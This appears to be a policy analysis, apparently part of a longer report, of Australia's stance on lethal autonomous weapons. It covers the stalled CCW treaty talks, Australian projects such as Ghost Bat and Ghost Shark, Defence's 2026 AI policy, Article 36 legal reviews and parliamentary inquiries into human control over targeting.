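Before the last round, supporters of a treaty had given up the guarantee that the outcome would be legally binding, but Russia still wanted more concessions. Its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Ziegler also names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a legally binding ban. Løvold doesn't mention Australia, so we can't tell from that account how Australia viewed these concessions.

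The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. That description is generous but has some basis, because the previous mandate covered only "elements of an instrument" and the new one covers the instrument itself. Van Rooijen, the coalition's director, replied that autonomous weapons technology was already in use and that delay put civilians at risk. The new mandate doesn't require the text to contain any prohibitions, and any state can still block the text at the end.

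### Is the CCW a dead end?

In 2023 Byrne blamed a handful of militarised states, "most notably Russia", for using the consensus rule to prevent any outcome. SafeGround stated flatly in an unsigned primer that "no decisive progress can be made in the CCW".

The record mostly supports them. The CCW adopted its last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The expert group had a mandate to recommend a policy option by 2021 but failed to do so. In the general debate before the review conference, Panama complained that states were using consensus as a veto (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026, also an automatic transcript). In November 2026 a large majority wanted negotiations but didn't get them.

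However, Byrne's claim that consensus blocks any outcome was too strong. The September report is an outcome, and future negotiators could use its definition in any forum. The CCW can evidently produce whatever Russia and the United States will accept, which at present includes descriptions and general principles but no new prohibitions. It can therefore provide shared terms and voluntary guidance, but not a binding treaty unless one or both of them change their policy.

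This makes Australia's preference for the CCW hard to interpret. Some states that want a treaty prefer the same forum. South Africa, for example, asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September and in the same speech warned against moving the work elsewhere. But a state that doubts the need for new law loses nothing by confining the talks to a body that can't create any. Australia's complaints about obstruction suggest that its attachment to the CCW is sincere, but they would be more convincing if Australia said how long it was prepared to wait.

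The international coalition Stop Killer Robots has been slower than SafeGround to give up on the CCW talks in Geneva. In August 2026, it asked states to support a mandate for a CCW protocol and pointed to a procedural option if they couldn't agree by consensus (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In October it added that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. By that standard, they should have rejected the text they adopted in November. Trying the CCW first was still sensible, because governments that want to keep the talks there now have to explain their recent failure.

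### A treaty without the main military powers

The alternative is for willing states to write their own treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could veto either text. More than a hundred states have joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

Singapore stated the objection to this in September. It also hopes for binding rules, but said that if the states with significant capabilities stayed out of such a treaty, "it would then hardly be considered effective". Japan also wants to keep the talks among the CCW's members because they include the major players.

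The landmine treaty shows that an agreement can achieve a great deal without the United States or Russia. Many of the states that joined had mines in the ground or in stockpiles, and their decisions to clear and destroy them did not depend on either country. The stigma against mines also seems to have influenced some states that did not join. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

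Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines. Armies had used landmines for decades and many could manage without them, whereas the main military powers expect autonomy to become more useful. Fewer states also build autonomous weapons. In her 2023 article, Byrne lists Russia, China, Israel, India, the United States, Britain and Australia among the leading developers of military AI. A treaty that none of these countries joined would mostly restrain states that weren't making the most advanced weapons, although it might stop those states from buying them.

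The precedent weakened further in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. All five were among the 21 states Australia spoke for in New York, and they are unlikely to accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target soldiers while Russia remains free to use them.

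A separate treaty could still restrict sales, and it might gradually influence countries that don't join, as Docherty and Minor expect. But its supporters shouldn't promise that it would soon protect anyone from Russian or American weapons.

The objection is also weaker when Australia makes it, because Australia is on Byrne's list, and its joining would mean the treaty bound at least one country that builds these systems. Australia belongs to both of the earlier treaties even though its main ally belongs to neither. The cluster munition treaty allows members to conduct military operations alongside states that haven't joined, and negotiators could presumably write a similar clause for autonomous weapons. That clause would be harder to apply because AUKUS includes cooperation on AI, and allies that share targeting software can't separate their conduct as easily as allies that stock different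 bombs.

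## Australia's autonomous weapons projects and the rules that govern them

Byrne counts Australia among the leading developers of military AI, and the government's spending supports her claim. It is harder to establish whether Australia is building autonomous weapons, because many of its projects automate steering but not necessarily targeting.

### What Australia is building

The campaign's fullest survey is still Caldwell's 2020 report, *Australia Out of the Loop*. It covers the Department of Defence and the armed forces, arms manufacturers, universities and technology companies. Byrne has since updated parts of it in Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024), in other articles, and in a podcast, SafeGround's *Unpacking Australia's Arms Industry* (2025). The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*,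 a chapter of a committee report from early 2026, gives official information on the larger projects. The table combines these accounts with Powell's reporting.

| System and maker | What it does | Armed? | Human role in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat (Boeing Australia) | Uncrewed combat aircraft that flies alongside crewed jets | Yes | The air force says a person is always in control |
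| Ghost Shark (Anduril Australia) | Long-range undersea vehicle for surveillance and strike | Has a strike capability | Not described |
| Bluebottle (Ocius) | Patrol vessel that runs on sun, wind and waves | No | None needed |
| Drone 40 (DefendTex) | Small loitering munition | Yes | Mainly human-controlled in 2020, but able to form an autonomous swarm |
| OWL (Innovaero and Insitu Pacific) | Loitering munition with a 200 km range and 30 minutes of searching | Yes | Not described |
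| Warfighter (Cyborg Dynamics and BIA5) | Ground vehicle | Yes | Remote operator, as of 2025 |
| Cerberus GLH (Skyborne Technologies) | Backpack-sized drone that fires grenades | Yes | Remote operator, as of 2025 |
| Athena AI | Software that identifies and selects targets | Not a weapon by itself | Depends on the weapon that carries it |

The two Ghost projects have grown quickly. Ghost Bat began as Loyal Wingman, and in January 2020 the government put A$40 million towards three prototypes. In December 2025 it added A$1.4 billion for a first operational fleet, and Powell puts the whole investment at more than A$2 billion. Anduril delivered three Ghost Shark prototypes before the government announced a A$1.7 billion fleet in September 2025. The first production vehicle left the factory the following month. Orders for cheap drones are worth far less. In August 2025, Defence announced the purchase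 of 300 from Australian companies for A$1.5 million, or about A$5,000 each.

Byrne and Caldwell focused particularly on the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, which brought Defence, universities and arms companies together. The government awarded the centre A$50 million for its first seven years, starting in 2017, but it has since disbanded. Byrne now describes the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a Defence body that turns new technology into usable equipment, as a main source of funding for military AI. Turillazzi (2026) gives the accelerator's budget as up to A$3.8 billion over a decade, though its work covers much more than autonomy.

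The government has committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems, a total that includes systems other than autonomous weapons. The largest budget among the projects the committee lists, A$2.45 billion, is for four Tritons, which are remotely piloted patrol aircraft.

The 2020 report also overstates at least one purchase. Caldwell refers to an agreement to supply the air force with Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, but the announcement she quotes describes only a distribution deal between the manufacturer and an Australian company that hoped to meet Defence's future needs.

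### From a self-steering vehicle to an autonomous weapon

Caldwell described the Loyal Wingman prototypes as "fully autonomous aircraft". Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the air force's head of capability, told the parliamentary committee in November 2025 that "semi-autonomous" was the right term. Ghost Bat had by then flown more than 100 times, always with a person in control, either on the ground or in another aircraft. Soon afterwards, according to Powell, one shot down a target drone with a missile. The test shows that the aircraft can carry and fire a weapon, but not that it can choose a target. Hogan was describing how the air force operated Ghost Bat at the time, and he didn't promise that this wouldn't change.

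Ghost Shark is probably the harder case. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so an operator ashore can't easily approve an attack by a vehicle hidden at depth. Baker's point about communications links therefore applies especially to Ghost Shark. If the navy wants it to attack ships far from home, it must either bring the vehicle near the surface to receive approval or let it select targets within limits set beforehand. The committee's chapter describes Ghost Shark as having a strike capability but doesn't specify who would approve a strike.

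If the navy set tight enough limits, the treaty Byrne wants might allow even a Ghost Shark that selected ships by itself, as it would allow a munition that hunts radars. The smaller companies' grenade-firing drones and armed ground vehicles are more likely to breach her proposed prohibitions, because armies have obvious uses for them against soldiers.

Byrne accepts that these vehicles aren't yet autonomous weapons. She said on the 2025 podcast that a human operator does any targeting by remote control "at this stage". She worried that somebody would combine them with software like Athena AI. In February 2026, she reported that the companies were publicising this combination, with the targeting software built into the Warfighter. This is her best evidence that the technology is moving in the direction she fears. The combined system is still not an autonomous weapon if an operator decides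 whether to fire.

Byrne has also argued that little work remains to turn existing technology into an autonomous weapon. In the 2020 interview, she told SafeGround that Toby Walsh had estimated it would take about four weeks to make a crude one. If he was right, it is not very reassuring that Australia doesn't have one, and restricting self-steering vehicles would achieve little, since the missing part is mostly software. The important rule is the one on who selects and attacks targets, and Byrne's "slippery slope" argument depends on Australia not having such a rule.

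### Research at universities

Her case about universities has the same problem. When Rodsted asked in 2020 whether universities were working on killer robots, or at least on the technology, Byrne answered, "The short answer is probably." She added that nobody outside could know how much of the research went into weapons. She could point to work on sensors and autonomy, and to partnerships with Defence that would make it easy to turn that work into weapons.

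Caldwell found no easily identifiable policy at any Australian university that would keep its research out of fully autonomous weapons. She also wrote that most of the universities with Defence partnerships had contracts giving Defence exclusive rights to the resulting technology. These facts support Byrne's request for written policies. Some of Caldwell's examples are much weaker. She includes an automated welding machine from the Defence Materials Technology Centre because its mapping technology could end up in a weapon, but almost any robotics research would be suspect by that standard.

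The most direct example is an A$9 million project at the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra, in partnership with the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, on building ethics and law into autonomous weapons. Byrne considered it the most troubling investment, despite its modest budget, because Australia was studying how to make such weapons ethical and lawful instead of ruling them out. The project presupposes that somebody may want the weapons, but it isn't evidence that anyone was building one, and the research could also show that ethics and law can't be built into them.

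Caldwell was more favourable to another of the centre's projects, a system that would advise operators on the legal and ethical aspects of a fire mission in near real time. She thought tools that assist human decisions could be a positive advance. So the campaign doesn't object to putting legal knowledge into software, provided a person still makes the decision.

### What Defence has promised about human control

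Byrne's main criticism is that Defence talks about law, ethics and accountability but hasn't committed to human control over the critical functions. In the record up to 2020, the nearest thing to a commitment was a policy that a human would always have some part in lethal decisions. Caldwell objected that the policy didn't specify how large a part. Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, had assured Walsh in a letter that there would "always be human interaction with autonomous systems", which could mean anything from approving each target to switching the weapon on.

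Defence usually answers by pointing to its "system of control", a set of overlapping policies, procedures and oversight arrangements that applies to all weapons. In her 2023 article for Declassified Australia, Byrne objected that the framework has no specific provisions for autonomy. Defence can reasonably reply that several general safeguards may together ensure human control even if none guarantees it alone. But neither an officer nor the company that builds a loitering munition can work out from the framework whether the weapon may select its own targets.

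Defence also held an ethics workshop in Canberra in 2019. The resulting report, published in February 2021, includes a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance. Byrne complained in 2020 that these discussions were closed to independent voices. That was somewhat unfair, because the Australian Department of Defence (2021) reports more than 100 participants, including academics, international organisations and the media, though its list doesn't mention campaign groups. Five years after the report came out, Byrne wrote that Defence still hadn't formally adopted the checklist.

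Another minister, Penny Wong, made the clearest promise when she told the Security Council in September 2025 that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne quoted this at the start of her February 2026 article and ended by asking, in effect, whether Australian policy would make it a rule.

### The AI policy of March 2026

A month later, the Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which doesn't require a person to select the target or approve the attack. The policy requires that AI be lawful and follow principles such as reliability, and that controls be proportionate to the risk. It calls human judgement and accountability "central" to responsible use.

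Instead, each AI system's "Accountable Officer" must make sure it has an appropriate "control model". The policy's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming. The right model depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. This flexibility makes sense because the policy covers weapons, logistics software and office work, but Defence could have written a stricter rule for weapons. The policy's short section on weapons mentions only legal review.

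The policy therefore weakens Byrne's description of Australian AI warfare as "unregulated", which she published before the policy appeared, but not her main criticism. It also fits her complaint that Defence responds to questions about control by talking about accountability. The officer accountable for a system changes during the system's life. The policy's examples are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, who need not be present at an attack. Accountability gives these officers a reason to be careful beforehand, but it doesn't ensure that a person decides on a particular strike.

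It also doesn't close the gap in criminal liability that Byrne describes, because an official can be answerable to Defence for an error without having committed a crime. Glen Schafer, who ran the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, suggested to Powell that records of every data point and decision would make a system "discoverable". Good records would help investigators establish what went wrong, but they wouldn't show that the commander could have predicted it.

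The policy may be stricter in one respect than Byrne's criticism suggests, because it requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. An executive at an electronic warfare company argues in The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) that no system that learns in the field can meet this standard. His company builds such systems, including jammers that disrupt drones' control links, so he has an interest in a looser rule. He does accept the standard for AI that helps to kill.

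If Defence enforced the traceability requirement literally, it would exclude many of the opaque weapons that worry the campaign. Australia would then be requiring domestically something that the expert group's final report in Geneva left out. However, a weapon can be traceable without being under human control. For example, a simple weapon that attacked anything above a certain temperature would be perfectly traceable.

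Much depends on the detailed rules under the policy, which Defence hasn't finished. An article on The Cove, the Army's professional development site, calls the policy right but agrees with outside analysts that it gives too little detail on implementation. Defence is still reviewing how its targeting doctrine should reflect the new principles. The article says existing doctrine doesn't specify what standard a soldier should apply when AI makes the recommendation, an ally owns the tool and there are only seconds to decide. Byrne has a similar worry about AUKUS, whose members are developing weapons together but may interpret humanitarian law differently. She argues that a treaty would give them shared requirements.

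### Article 36 reviews

Defence's other main safeguard is the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. When a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Defence says it reviews new and materially modified weapons before buying them and before using them in operations, and won't deploy a weapon it can't use lawfully. Under the 2026 policy, personnel are to seek legal advice as early as possible and repeat reviews as needed.

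The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* goes too far in reading Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting. Article 36 requires a review, and the reviewers decide what the rest of the law requires. They could approve a weapon that selects its own targets if they thought it could distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough in the intended setting.

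That possibility was at issue in a 2019 exchange. Peter Tesch, a deputy secretary of Defence, told a Senate committee that all Australian weapons "are and will be compliant" with the country's legal obligations. Caldwell replied that Australia would then never deploy a fully autonomous weapon, so it might as well rule them out. She was assuming that such weapons are always illegal, which is the point in dispute. But if Defence agreed with her about the law, a ban would not restrict it any further. Its refusal to rule these weapons out suggests that it expects some of them to pass a review.

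### The inquiry into whether existing law is enough

A defence subcommittee of the federal parliament examined this disagreement in its inquiry into Defence's annual report for 2022–23. Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* sets out the evidence. Much of the case for new limits came from the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission dated 5 February 2024, *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry*.

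The Commission called Article 36 reviews a critical safeguard but said they lack transparency and accountability. No mechanism ensures that states carry them out, the process relies on good faith, and states need not disclose the results. The Commission also argued that AI could never apply the proportionality rule, however it develops, because it can't understand the value of human life. The Commission wanted an "informed" human in the loop, aware of automation bias, and a ban on military technology that can't work with such a person in the loop.

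Rain Liivoja, who leads research on law and future warfare at the University of Queensland, took a different view, telling the subcommittee in March 2024 that international humanitarian law was a "sufficient foundational basis", although many rules might need to be reinterpreted. He conceded that autonomy could make it hard to find an individual with the intent and knowledge that criminal liability requires. In that case, he said, the state that chose to use the weapon would be responsible.

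The subcommittee found that existing law, particularly Article 36, was "up to the task". It also accepted that state responsibility would apply if no individual was responsible. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its review obligations.

Liivoja's view is plausible, because the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to any weapon, including those nobody imagined when states wrote the rules. But the Commission complained that outsiders can't tell whether Defence has applied the rules properly, and the subcommittee didn't answer that complaint. Parliament could reduce the problem without a treaty, for instance by requiring Defence to publish a summary of each review with the secret details removed. State responsibility is only a partial substitute for a criminal trial, because it can lead to compensation but doesn't punish the person who launched the weapon.

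The subcommittee also drew selectively on its witnesses' evidence. Liivoja's own research group had called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked for more public consultation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which is far more enthusiastic about military AI than the Commission, also wanted humans in or on the loop for lethal systems, as did the research organisation RAND Australia. Despite this agreement, the subcommittee's concluding comments recommend testing, training and legal compliance but not a minimum level of human control. That omission supports Byrne's case more than the dispute over Article 36 does.

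The committee returned to the subject in its next inquiry, which produced the chapter on uncrewed systems in early 2026. RAND told it that Defence had revised its guide to legal reviews and added a "functional" review for emerging technologies such as AI. This could address part of the difficulty with weapons whose behaviour depends on software. The committee admitted that it had received limited evidence of how Defence ensures compliance, yet said it was satisfied that the armed forces were complying. It recommended that the government ensure its regulation of autonomous systems is "fit for purpose", but did not say what that would require. Its two other recommendations on these systems were about cheap drones and faster production.

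Neither chapter cites SafeGround or Byrne. The campaign may still have made a submission, since committees cite selectively, but its arguments reached the published findings mainly through the Human Rights Commission.

Exports are another gap, because Defence's promise of legal review covers only the weapons of Australia's own forces. Byrne reports that a written parliamentary question in April 2023 raised the risks of exporting these technologies. The reply on behalf of the defence minister, Richard Marles, didn't confirm whether Australian companies were exporting them, and said there was "no widely agreed definition of autonomous weapons". That excuse is weaker now that the expert group in Geneva has agreed on a description. Byrne also worries about components and software, which a buyer can adapt for a new purpose. An American company bought Athena AI in 2025, so Australian rules may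 have less influence over where Athena's software goes.

### The members of parliament

Byrne wants Parliament to do more than review Defence's annual reports. Her 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs quotes the Labor MPs Andrew Leigh and Maria Vamvakinou. It reports Vamvakinou's argument that advances in technology require new thinking about human rights, and that regulation and oversight are needed to "future proof" those rights. Her argument supports regulation in general but doesn't commit her to the treaty Byrne wants.

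The Parliamentary Pledge is more specific. Any current member of a national, state or regional parliament can sign it by emailing the international coalition. According to SafeGround's 2025 primer, signatories declare that "machines should not kill people" and promise to support negotiations on a law that ensures meaningful human control. The pledge doesn't mention national policy, so an Australian member could keep it without asking Defence for a rule on who selects the target.
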